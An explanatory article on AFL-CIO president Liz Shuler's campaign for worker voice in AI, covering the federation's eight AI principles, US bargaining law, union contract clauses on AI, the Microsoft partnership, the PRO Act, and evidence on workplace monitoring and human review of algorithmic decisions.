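# Liz Shuler on AI and work: worker voice, bargaining and job protections

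## Who Liz Shuler is and how her argument about AI developed, 2021–2026

Liz Shuler (born 1970) is the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. She grew up in Gladstone, Oregon, where her father worked on power lines for a utility and belonged to a union. Her mother, a secretary at the same utility, had no union. Shuler's first job after college was with the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), trying to organize the utility's clerical staff. She later lobbied for the union, became secretary-treasurer of the AFL-CIO in 2009, and took over as president when Richard Trumka died in August 2021. She won a full term in June 2022, the first woman to do so, and a second in June 2026. She argues that workers should have a say in how companies design and use artificial intelligence (AI), that rules should limit how it is used to watch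 and manage people, and that those who lose work to it should get support.

The AFL-CIO is an association of separate unions, its affiliates. Bose (2021), in *U.S. labor movement's next frontier is the tech industry, AFL-CIO's Shuler says*, counted 57 affiliates with 12.5 million workers four months into her presidency. By June 2026 there were 65, with 15 million workers, according to the Maritime Trades Department's *Shuler, Redmond Reelected at AFL-CIO* (2026), a reprint of the federation's news release. Most of the increase in members came from the Service Employees International Union, which brought in 2 million. The federation's count also includes members abroad. US union membership in 2025 was about 14.7 million, or 10% of workers, according to the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO President Liz Shuler to discuss AI and the future of work*. About nine in ten American workers therefore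 belong to no union, which partly explains why Shuler asks for laws as well as contracts.

A federation can lobby legislators, coordinate campaigns, mobilize voters and set common positions, but it cannot bargain for its affiliates. The affiliates do their own collective bargaining, negotiating binding contracts with employers on pay and working conditions. For example, SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, negotiated the AI terms its members won in 2023. Shuler's speeches and her convention's resolutions do not bind employers unless affiliates negotiate their proposals into contracts or legislators write them into law.

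She wants those contracts and laws to deal largely with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. Kullgren (2023), in *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*, reported one of her examples, in which an algorithm at some unionized hotels set the staff's daily schedules and put the expensive rooms first, and shifts became harder and less predictable. Such software does part of a supervisor's work, and the workers keep their jobs but on worse terms.

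### Opportunity and a seat at the table, 2019–2023

The AFL-CIO took up automation before Shuler led it. Its Commission on the Future of Work and Unions reported in 2019, and in January 2021, with Trumka still president, the federation launched a Technology Institute. Campbell (2021), in *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace*, wrote that the institute was meant to amplify workers' say in how automation and AI affect their jobs. The federation now credits Shuler with creating the institute, and its release on her re-election lists it among the achievements of her first full term, although that term began seventeen months after the launch. She was at least an early advocate. In February 2021, as secretary-treasurer, she gave a presentation on technological change, and SAG-AFTRA (2021), in its notice, summed up the federation's view of such change as "an opportunity for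 unions".

Her first prominent remarks on technology as president were about the workers who build it. At a Reuters conference on December 3, 2021, she called the tech industry the next frontier for union organizing and pointed to walkouts over racial justice and sexual harassment. Bose's report does not mention AI. In January 2023, at a labor summit held alongside the CES electronics show in Las Vegas, she used "next frontier" to describe workers' influence over technology in every industry. "Workers must have a voice when it comes to decisions about technology," she said, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Labor Innovation & Technology Summit*, arguing that nobody knows the jobs better than the people who do them. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator opened the event with remarks written by ChatGPT, which was then a few weeks old.

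Three strands run through her statements over the rest of 2023, and they pull in somewhat different directions.

One of Shuler's demands is for laws on AI. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary safety commitments by large AI companies. In an AFL-CIO statement, Shuler welcomed them as "only a first step" and asked for laws centered on workers and consumers. She praised the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October. Craig (2023), in *Today's AFL-CIO Press Clips*, quotes her as saying that AI needs frameworks that put "human values — not corporate profits" first.

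Shuler also spoke about workers' fear of technology. In a pre-Labor Day speech on August 29, with Hollywood's writers and actors on strike, she said workers expected technology to cut their pay and worsen their jobs: "It's going to dehumanize us." She wanted to be "damn sure that the benefits and wealth created are shared". Kullgren reported that she also told reporters the institute was studying which contract language protects jobs, partly so the federation could take its own proposals to Congress.

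On September 13, 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, brought technology executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, to a closed meeting with more than 60 senators, NBC Bay Area reported. Shuler was one of the few labor leaders there. In a statement before the meeting, she said workers were "tired of being guinea pigs in an AI live experiment" (Michigan Public, 2023). She also said AI could empower workers and raise prosperity, "but only if workers are centered", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*. She told the senators about the experience of Ed Stackhouse, who rated search and AI results for Google. He said poor working conditions for raters make the results less reliable, according to the United Campus Workers of Georgia's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*.

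In a talk at Harvard on December 1, Shuler described what she had told the executives. According to the drafted text, *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (Shuler, 2023), she urged companies to involve workers while research is still under way, use their expertise, and retrain those whose roles change. One benefit she listed was "Make your companies more profitable." She traced the idea to the IBEW, where she had seen workers and companies collaborate on new technology. In the same talk she celebrated auto workers, screenwriters and hotel staff who had refused to let employers automate their jobs, and said strikes were sometimes a last resort. Ten days later the AFL-CIO and Microsoft (2023) announced a partnership on AI and the workforce.

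### The Workers First principles, October 2025

By 2025 a new administration was in the White House, and the federation was putting more of its effort into the states. That summer it set up a task force of state federations to press for AI laws. In the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, called the union push a "Luddite-inspired campaign" and predicted slower growth in wages and output. He said unions should instead press Congress for better programs for displaced workers. Seth Harris, a former labor adviser to Biden, replied that it was reasonable to try to reduce the risks even though so much about AI's effect on jobs was unknown.

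On October 15, 2025, the federation published its principles, the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They are the fullest statement of what Shuler's movement wants, and there are eight:

1. Stronger labor rights and wider collective bargaining, so that employers negotiate over a new technology when they adopt it.
2. Guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work, including human review of automated decisions and a right to appeal them.
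3. Protection of copyright and intellectual property, so that no one trains AI on creative work without consent and pay.
4. Training that puts workers first, through union programs and apprenticeships.
5. A place for worker voice in AI research and development, above all where public money pays for it.
6. Transparency and accountability, with legal liability for AI systems that do harm.
7. Government purchasing that sets the standard for responsible use.
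8. Protection of civil rights and of democracy, including against deepfakes in elections.

The federation's first principle already includes Atkinson's remedy, asking for advance notice, income support and retraining when AI displaces people. His disagreement with the unions is narrower. The federation wants ordinary people to help decide "how, when and if new technology is deployed", and a defender of labor-saving machines cannot accept giving them a say in the "if".

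Shuler's remarks at the launch were mild. She rejected "the false choice" between American competitiveness and workers' rights, and spoke of "equitable, human-centered innovation". The harshest line in the AFL-CIO's release came from Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions and called unregulated AI an "existential threat" to workers and humanity.

### Alarm and elections, 2026

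Shuler's tone hardened within months. On January 21, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, she warned of a large-scale revolt if corporate leaders used AI to put "people out on the street with no path forward" (Common Dreams, 2026). On April 16, she joined Senator Bernie Sanders and other union presidents at a press conference against "AI oligarchs" and said, "We are here to sound the alarms on AI" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*, 2026). The teachers' union AFT quotes her as calling the race to deploy AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous".

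At the National Press Club in Washington on April 28, Shuler called unregulated AI "the single biggest threat to working people of our lifetime". The word "unregulated" matters, because in the same talk she denied that workers were "anti-technology" and called them "anti-greed" instead. She cited a federation survey of workers to support limits on AI. She mostly pressed politicians of both parties. The National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground* quotes her as saying, "We don't care if you're Gavin Newsom or Donald Trump." Until legislators acted, she said, unions would keep winning what they could through bargaining and strikes. That spring the Technology Institute also helped lead a letter to Congress from 40 organizations, which the Economic Policy Institute reproduced in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

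The federation's convention met in Minneapolis from June 7 to 10. Delegates re-elected Shuler unopposed. Her new term is five years, according to People's World's *Labor jumps full force into 2026 election battles*. Delegates also adopted Resolution 7, which the North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* marks as a priority. Most of the AFL-CIO's *Resolution 7* (2026) concerns trade, manufacturing, government purchasing and energy. Its AI section restates the eight principles and builds a campaign on three objectives.

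"Guardrails" means worker-centered legislation in every state to protect against harms such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and danger to health. In government, technology should not decide people's rights or be an excuse to cut positions. Under "guarantees," the delegates want to prevent job loss through bargaining, legislation and executive action, and they want employers and technology companies to share responsibility with government for a stronger safety net. "Growth" covers training workers, giving them a share of the economic gains, and including them at every stage of innovation. It also includes a demand that public and private employers bargain over the development of AI as well as its deployment.

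The section closes with an ultimatum to elected leaders: they can stand with Big Tech or with working people, "But you can't do both." Shuler told Axios something similar in *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026): "You're either with workers or you're with millionaires." The threat is less definite than it sounds, because a candidate who ignores the eight principles in Resolution 7 does not automatically lose labor's endorsement. Delegates at the same convention did make support for collective bargaining a condition of endorsement, in another resolution, but they attached no such condition to AI in Resolution 7.

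In an interview just after the convention, Shuler told the Semafor reporter Eleanor Mueller how she planned to apply the pressure. Local labor councils would direct members to their state legislatures, because little was happening federally "with the tech bros in charge of the White House", and unions would make AI "the driving issue" in the midterm and presidential elections. She rejected a moratorium on building data centers, which Sanders supports, and was unenthusiastic about a proposal that AI companies give the government equity so that the public shares in their returns. She said she wanted to make sure that workers "are the ones driving this".

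### How far her position moved

Shuler was still calling for partnership with employers on June 5, two days before the convention opened, although the Harvard talk and the Press Club speech together suggest that she had given up on it. In an interview for *Can unions power the AI economy?*, a Fortune newsletter for chief executives (Brady, 2026), she contrasted a "slash and burn" future with one in which companies and unions "get workers in the lab" and develop technology together. She held up the Microsoft agreement as a model and wished that more chief executives would take the same leap of faith. She was addressing executives, but she had made a similar appeal on March 26 at the federation's own AI summit, which company representatives attended alongside unions and academics. There she called for "unconventional partnerships", according to *This Is How We Build A Future That Works For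 All* (National AFL-CIO News, 2026). Even in Resolution 7, the delegates promise to work with businesses "willing to choose a different path forward".

The demand for legislation was not new either, since Shuler had made it in July 2023. But she came to rely less on persuasion and more on threats, most clearly in her dealings with government. In 2023 she looked forward to partnering with the administration on AI. By 2026 she was organizing voters around the issue and treating the White House as an obstacle. The loss of a friendly president probably explains a good deal of this. Shuler herself also points to how fast AI is evolving and how much wealth it concentrates, and both explanations fit the dates.

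On the same day as the Fortune interview, Shuler published an op-ed in The Contrarian that did not center on alarm about AI. *America's Workers Are Fighting Back — and Winning* (Shuler, 2026) opened by recalling what workers faced at the time of the previous convention: rising prices, crumbling infrastructure, lost manufacturing jobs and the costs of the pandemic. AI is not on that list, which reflects how recently it rose to the top of her agenda.

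Shuler's claim that workers know the job best has hardly changed. She made it in Las Vegas in January 2023, at Harvard that December, and to Brady in June 2026: "Who knows best how workplaces function", she asked, than the people who work there? It is a good argument for consulting nurses or hotel housekeepers about a tool they will have to use, and an employer can accept it out of self-interest. It has much less force where the tool works well and the employer no longer needs the worker. Shuler has always had a different argument for that case, about power, which also appeared in the Harvard talk, in her praise for the strikers.

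## How workers would get a say: from the research lab to the union contract

American labor law requires an employer to bargain with the union that represents its workers, but it gives the union no right to bargain with the company that sells the employer its software. By the time a hotel or hospital buys a scheduling or diagnostic tool, the vendor has already decided most of what the tool can do. This is why Shuler wants worker voice, her term for workers' influence over a technology, to begin in the research lab.

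### Before there is anything to deploy

The federation's fifth principle would require publicly funded AI research to include workers and unions. The AFL-CIO's main argument is that developers who ignore a product's future users tend to build it badly. The seventh principle relies on government's power as a customer. Under it, no federal, state or local agency would adopt AI tools that affect work or services without negotiating with its workers while the tools are still at an early stage.

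The federation does not say who would choose the workers' representatives in a research project, or whether those representatives could stop the project. If a funding agency required worker representation as a condition of its grants, a lab that refused would presumably lose the money. Companies funded by investors could ignore the requirement, and such companies build most of the leading AI models.

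Purchasing looks more promising because the agency that buys the system also employs the people who will use it. But federal law lets an agency choose whether to bargain over the technology its staff work with. President Trump has also stripped many federal workers of bargaining rights by executive order, a move the AFL-CIO was still fighting when Shuler spoke to Brady in June 2026. For now, the seventh principle has better prospects in states and cities whose laws protect public-sector bargaining.

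### Notice, and what the law makes an employer negotiate

The first principle is that labor and management should negotiate the adoption of a technology, but a union has to find out about the technology first. The sample documents in the Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) show the usual order: a request for information, then a demand to bargain, then proposed contract language, with separate versions for teachers, support staff and university employees. The association works under state law because the federal statute excludes public employees, but private-sector unions take much the same steps.

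That statute, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are known as the mandatory subjects. Before changing any of them, the employer must notify the union, hand over relevant information and negotiate in good faith, but it does not have to agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect, and the union can strike. Some business decisions fall outside the mandatory subjects even though they eliminate jobs. The employer can make those decisions alone, but it must still negotiate with the union over consequences such as severance and transfers, which is called effects bargaining.

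Whether adopting AI is itself a mandatory subject depends largely on how one reads two Supreme Court cases, neither of them about computers.

In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer in California replaced its unionized maintenance workers with a contractor's employees to save money. The Court held that the company should have bargained first, because the same work continued in the same plant, the company had made no capital investment, and the union could have offered to reduce labor costs. The justices upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted a narrow ruling. He included a decision to "invest in labor-saving machinery" among those that employers could make without bargaining.

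In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company dropped a nursing home as a client after a fee dispute and dismissed about 35 people. The Court ruled that the company had to bargain with the union over the effects of the decision but not over the decision itself. The majority reasoned that when a decision about the direction of a business eliminates jobs, the employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. It gave weight to management's possible need for speed, flexibility and secrecy. In a footnote, it took no position on automation, leaving it to be judged on the facts of each case.

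Where software takes over the same tasks in the same office to cut the wage bill, the case looks like *Fibreboard*. The Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026) reports that Joseph Bellgowan of SEIU Local 517M, a public employees' union in Michigan, made a similar argument, saying that an AI system doing a state employee's work "is subcontracting". He was arguing about the state's own contracting rules, to which *Fibreboard* does not apply. Where AI comes with heavy investment or changes what the company sells, the employer can cite Stewart and the 1981 ruling. Many deployments will have some of each. The employer's reason for the purchase matters a good deal, so employers have a motive to talk about quality and strategy and keep quiet about payroll.

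Unions have a clearer right to bargain over monitoring than over a company's decision to buy software that replaces workers. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, ruled in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras, as the Center for American Progress notes in *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*.

If an employer refuses to bargain, the union files a charge with the board, and the board's general counsel, a presidential appointee, decides whether to prosecute. The board can order the company to negotiate, and sometimes to restore jobs with back pay, but it cannot fine the company. If the employer's only violation was failing to bargain over the effects of a decision, the usual award is limited back pay, sometimes just two weeks' worth. The new system may have been running for a year or more by the time the board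 issues its order.

### What unions have put into contracts

A contract clause avoids much of this uncertainty because it binds the employer whatever the courts decide about automation. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the terms of several such clauses that unions won in 2023.

The Writers Guild, whose eastern branch belongs to the AFL-CIO, struck that year and won a rule that AI-generated text does not count as "literary material". A studio that gives a writer an AI draft to rework must therefore pay and credit the writer as if no AI had been involved. It also cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT. Each company must meet with the guild at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how it uses and plans to use generative AI. Studios may still experiment with generative AI.

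The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck too. Its contract covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of real performers. To use one, a producer must get the performer's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, and pay for the days the performer would have worked in person, at the performer's own daily rate or the minimum, whichever is higher. This removes much of the saving from replacing the actor with a replica. Actors have much weaker protection against synthetic performers, which aren't based on any particular person. A producer who puts one in a role that would have gone to a human must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". Actors ratified a successor contract in 2026 with 91.42% in favor, according to the AFL-CIO's *‘Unions Change Lives’*.

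The Culinary Workers Union won a contract from Las Vegas casinos in late 2023 that gives workers $2,000 for each year of service if the employer eliminates their role because of "technology or AI." A housekeeper with ten years would leave with $20,000, well under a year's full-time pay, so the clause will seldom save a job that a machine can do cheaply. It helps the worker who loses the job and makes the employer think about when to cut it.

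UPS gave the Teamsters, who left the AFL-CIO in 2005, more say over the decision itself. A joint committee reviews planned technological changes. Under the contract, these include any meaningful change in equipment that alters working conditions or reduces the number of workers in a job classification. The company must give notice well in advance and reach agreements with the union about the change. If the technology creates new work that replaces or modifies what union members do, they get that work.

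When an employer breaks a clause like these, the union files a grievance, and if the two sides cannot settle it, an arbitrator usually makes a binding decision. This process works well for "pay the daily rate" but not for "meet twice a year", because a studio can attend every meeting and change nothing. Most American contracts forbid strikes until they expire, so the union usually cannot strike and has to wait two or three years to renegotiate, which is a long time in AI. The more of the work a system can do, the less pressure a strike puts on the employer, so workers have good reason to bargain early.

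### The Microsoft agreement and its results

Shuler's model for the earlier stages is the agreement that she and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on December 11, 2023. The agreement has three aims, according to the joint release (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's experts would teach labor leaders and workers about AI, with workshops through 2026. Labor leaders would give feedback directly to the company's developers, at summits meant to "co-design" technology. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft would also lobby together for apprenticeships, technical education and support for workers. Microsoft also entered a neutrality agreement, promising not to oppose efforts by its workers to join AFL-CIO unions.

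Microsoft can ignore the feedback without penalty, at least under the published terms. Social Europe, a European policy journal, identified consultation and information as the main elements of the deal and discussed it under the heading "Dependent on goodwill". In 2024, Microsoft hosted a two-day summit, closed to the press, for leaders of unions representing teachers, nurses, electrical workers and others. Asked how their advice would change products, Smith told GeekWire about work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating chores such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. That is useful to teachers, but Microsoft hardly needed a new partnership with labor to do it. By June 2026, Shuler was describing the partnership to Brady as work on training and on policies for responsible AI, but she did not name a product that workers had changed.

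Neutrality has produced much more, mostly because of an affiliate, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). The CWA had already negotiated its own neutrality agreement for video game workers in 2022, when Microsoft was seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. The federation's framework extended neutrality to groups that the CWA's agreement did not cover. More than 2,000 Microsoft game workers had joined the union by mid-2025, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*.

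Those workers now have contracts with AI terms. At the game company ZeniMax, Microsoft agreed to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to bargain over the impacts on request, according to CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. The law already requires effects bargaining close to this, so the workers gain early warning and a promise that an arbitrator can presumably enforce. In September 2026, nearly 2,000 workers at Blizzard won recall rights and guaranteed severance for anyone laid off, according to Jacobin's *Video Game Workers at Blizzard Won First Union Contracts* (2026). Refusenik's *Activision Game Testers Secure Their First Union Contract* (2026) reported that by December 5 more than 200 testers at Activision had ratified a three-year contract with limits on automated displacement.

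ZeniMax's testers unionized in 2023 but did not ratify their contract until June 2025, according to Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025). The Blizzard deal came after "years of company stalling", according to Grayson's *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract* (2026). Microsoft was planning another 1,600 layoffs at the time, according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *It's a new day at Blizzard*. Neutrality makes it easier to form a union, but it does not oblige a company to sign a contract soon or to keep its staff.

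### The PRO Act

Most employers are nothing like neutral. American companies spent $1.7 billion in 2025 to stop workers from forming unions, by the figure Brady cites.

The federation's main answer is the Protecting the Right to Organize Act, or PRO Act. It would let the labor board fine employers up to $50,000 for a typical violation of labor law, and it would bar employers from permanently replacing strikers. If a new union and an employer had no first contract after 90 days of bargaining, the act would let either side call in a mediator. If mediation produced no agreement within 30 days, arbitrators would write a binding contract. Under a rule like that, the ZeniMax testers might have had a first contract in 2023.

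The House passed the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on it. On December 2, 2026, In These Times' *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act* urged the incoming Democratic Congress to take it up. The bill would still need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and then the signature of President Trump, whose first administration threatened a veto.

The Economic Policy Institute's brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, makes the same recommendation. The AFL-CIO's Tech Institute helped produce the brief, which Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders wrote. They argue that workers need "countervailing power" because employers are bringing AI into a labor market already tilted against employees. The think tank's earlier set of proposals, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also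 called for removing AI-specific barriers to worker voice and banning the worst uses of AI.

The PRO Act would help more workers get unions and contracts and make defying the labor board more expensive. But it would not address the gap left by the Supreme Court, because it does not add the adoption of technology to the list of mandatory bargaining subjects. To satisfy the first principle, Congress would have to amend the definition of those subjects, or the board and the courts would have to extend *Fibreboard* to AI.

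### How many workers this would reach

In June 2026, Shuler pledged that unions would organize two million new members in five years, calling the number "a floor, not a ceiling". Unions had 14.7 million members in 2025, or 10% of wage and salary workers. If they lost no members, adding two million would raise that share to about 11.4% if employment stayed constant, or about 10.8% if it grew by 1% a year.

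Unions lose members through retirements, layoffs and closures. Shuler told the convention that unions had met an earlier ten-year goal of organizing a million workers in only three years. But official figures show that national membership rose by only about 400,000 between 2022 and 2025, from 14.3 million. The periods may not match exactly, and people who vote for a union often don't count as members until they have a contract. Even so, recruiting two million workers will probably raise membership by far less than that.

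Union contracts also cover some workers who have not joined. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, or 11.2%. They represent about 36% of workers in education, training and libraries, but 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. College-educated office workers are among the most exposed to AI, but few of them have a union to bargain for them.

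Some of labor's allies have concluded that organizing one employer at a time will not be enough. Under sectoral bargaining, a union and employers negotiate minimum terms for a whole industry, including firms with no union members. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues for this approach. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also considers industry standard boards, public bodies on which workers, employers and officials recommend or set minimum terms. Either approach would do more for a bank teller than the PRO Act alone, but would also depart further from American practice.

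### Does worker input make technology better?

Shuler tells executives that involving workers early improves the technology and raises profits. The evidence supports a weaker claim.

The most encouraging study for Shuler is probably a 2001 paper on American manufacturing plants by the economists Sandra Black and Lisa Lynch. Unionized plants that combined joint decision-making with pay incentives were more productive than comparable non-union plants, while unionized plants with traditional, adversarial labor relations were less productive. The way managers and workers dealt with each other seems to have made the difference. Equitable Growth's brief *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* takes a similar view of AI, with the German company Deutsche Telekom as its case study. But German works councils can block monitoring software until management reaches an agreement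 with them, so a success there is evidence for giving workers real power rather than only consulting them.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 change in German law, after which newly founded stock corporations of a certain size no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In their 2021 paper, companies with worker directors invested more in capital and showed no clear difference in profitability. This is evidence against the idea that worker representation deters investment, but it doesn't show that such companies are "more profitable." American evidence on ordinary unionization is less favorable. In a 2017 paper, Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared companies where unions narrowly won elections with companies where they narrowly lost, and found that the unionized ones went on to produce fewer and less influential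 patents.

These studies suggest that cooperation can be beneficial where workers have some real authority, and that a union victory in the United States does not reliably produce cooperation. None of the studies is about bringing workers into an AI lab.

Employers also object that bargaining is slow. Michael Reitz of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, similarly argues that governments should not need a union's permission to use AI, or judge a technology by whether it preserves existing jobs. But the duty to bargain does not give unions a veto, since an employer who negotiates in good faith to a deadlock can go ahead. The federation would add that a rushed system which staff cannot use also wastes time. Still, delaying a good tool means losing its benefits in the meantime, and unions are asking employers, and sometimes the public, to accept that loss so that workers can secure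 better terms.

Critics on the left worry that unions are too close to the AI companies. In September 2026, the AFT, its New York City local and Microsoft announced a national standard for AI in schools, with protections that AFT (2026) calls "legally enforceable". The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the union for signing with a company that funds the union's AI academy. The site is hostile to union leaders in general, but the conflict of interest is real. The discomfort also extends beyond socialists. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file pushback against leaders who embrace the technology. The Massachusetts teachers, whose union is outside the AFL-CIO, want AI kept out of public schools until educators fully understand its dangers.

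The AFT's defense is that neither Congress nor the states had produced meaningful rules for schools, and that an enforceable agreement with one large vendor is better than none. Shuler answered in 2024 that labor leaders "are not afraid to speak their minds", although she also told GeekWire that no disagreement with Microsoft had come up yet. Her federation has since called for legal liability for harmful AI systems and told politicians to choose between workers and Big Tech, so the partnership has not silenced it. But the partnership may have subtly affected the federation's priorities. The policies that the two partners agreed in 2023 to promote together covered skills, apprenticeships and economic support, but not a duty to bargain over AI.

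## Limits on surveillance and on management by software

For workers without a union contract, limits on what an employer's software may record or decide would have to come from law. The AFL-CIO lists most of the safeguards it wants in its second principle, on workplace guardrails, and its sixth, on transparency. It also calls for a ban on discriminatory algorithms in its eighth.

### A warehouse worker flagged for dismissal

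Suppose a woman picks orders in a non-union warehouse in Ohio. Her scanner logs every item and every pause, and software compares her speed with a target. After she falls below the target for several weeks, the software recommends dismissing her.

Amazon has used a system much like this. In 2018, a lawyer for the company told the labor board that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity without supervisors' input, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). Amazon denied that the system fired anyone automatically and said supervisors could override it.

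Ohio, like almost every state, lets an employer dismiss a worker for any reason that is not specifically illegal. The woman has a case if the real reason was an illegal one, such as her race, sex, age, disability or union activity. But no general federal law entitles her to see her data, get an explanation or have a person review the decision. The dismissal is probably lawful even if the scanner was faulty.

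Before the software flagged her, the federation's safeguards would require the company to disclose what data it collects and how it uses them, so she would know that her pauses counted. California, New York and a few other states already make large warehouses tell workers their quotas, but Ohio does not. Disclosure can fail if she overlooks the notice in a hiring packet, and it does not let her refuse the scanner.

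The federation wants "clear consent and opt-in requirements" for that. But people who need a job are likely to sign whatever they are given, which is why European data protection authorities rarely accept workers' consent as freely given. Consent would mean more for data that the company does not need to run the warehouse. The AFL-CIO objects to employers selling workers' data and using it in automation experiments, and a worker could refuse both and still do her job.

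The company would also have to test the system before and during use. A good test would show whether the software counts time lost to a jammed conveyor as idleness, and whether workers can meet the target without skipping breaks. The federation does not say who would run the tests or what result would stop the system. A federal proposal, the No Robot Bosses Act, would require testing for discriminatory effects, according to the Center for American Progress. Civil rights law may already forbid some of these effects, such as a uniform target that pushes out disabled workers. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on a policy's unequal effects, so a worker might have to sue at her own expense.

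If the software flagged a worker, she would be entitled to an explanation she could understand. To contest the decision, she would need to know which pauses counted against her and how the company set the target, not just that she reached 82% of it.

Human review comes next. A person with authority to change the decision examines it. A manager who sees only the worker's score and the recommendation has little reason to disagree, and one with 50 cases to clear that afternoon may simply approve them all. A serious reviewer would talk to the worker and check whether the conveyor had broken down.

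If the reviewer upheld the dismissal, the worker could appeal. The federation wants a right to appeal decisions about scheduling, pay and hiring as well as discipline and firing. It does not specify who would hear the appeal or whether she would be paid in the meantime. Union contracts usually let an outside arbitrator decide, but an appeal heard by her own manager would add little to the first review.

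Workers would also have the right to override AI based on their professional judgment, especially where safety is at stake. This right suits a nurse's job better than a warehouse worker's, but it might let a warehouse worker wait for help with a heavy box that the software had assigned to her alone. The principles do not address the hard cases, where the worker's judgment turns out to be wrong.

A colleague who reported that the system was causing injuries would have whistleblower protection. Federal safety law already forbids retaliation for safety complaints, but workers have only 30 days to file a claim with the government and cannot sue under that law themselves. The federation would also protect workers who report other misuse of AI. It would make employers and AI companies liable for harm, with "significant financial penalties". The penalties would deter little without disclosure, because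 workers might never learn that software had played a part in the decision.

In its first principle, the AFL-CIO also states that employers should not use AI against union organizing. It describes systems that alert managers when someone says the word "union", or that manipulate schedules to keep workers from organizing. Federal law already prohibits spying on organizers. But in testimony to the House Education and Workforce Committee, Steffens called the penalties "laughably slight", with some employers only having to post a notice admitting the violation. An employer that fires an organizer may have to reinstate the worker with back pay.

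Ordinary monitoring can also reveal organizing. For example, a scanner that tracks location shows who has been standing with whom. In 2022 the labor board's general counsel proposed treating intrusive monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would tend to deter organizing. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### Do human reviewers disagree with software?

Several experiments suggest that reviewers often follow bad recommendations. In a 2025 study led by Kyra Wilson at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favored one race, the participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time.

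Expertise helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, but even experts miss many of them. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A warehouse manager reviewing software's recommendations would usually have less training for the task than any of these radiologists.

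Human judgment can also make decisions worse. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a test to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired workers who quit or lost their jobs sooner. So human review probably helps most when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, such as the fact that the conveyor was broken.

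### Injuries and stress

The best summary of monitoring's effects is probably a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, which covered 94 samples totaling 23,461 people. Monitoring had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small positive one with stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive, which supports the federation's demand for disclosure.

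The evidence on injuries is more disputed. In December 2024, the staff of a Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries in 2023 than the industry average. They also described an internal Amazon study that linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon said a later internal review had found the study's analysis unsound. Comparisons between companies cannot separate the effect of software from that of heavy packages or more thorough record-keeping.

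Trucking offers a cleaner test, because a federal rule forced many truckers to adopt electronic logs at about the same time. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found that drivers then broke the limits on working hours, which the logs record, less often, but that crashes did not fall. Drivers for small companies were caught speeding more, apparently to make up for lost time.

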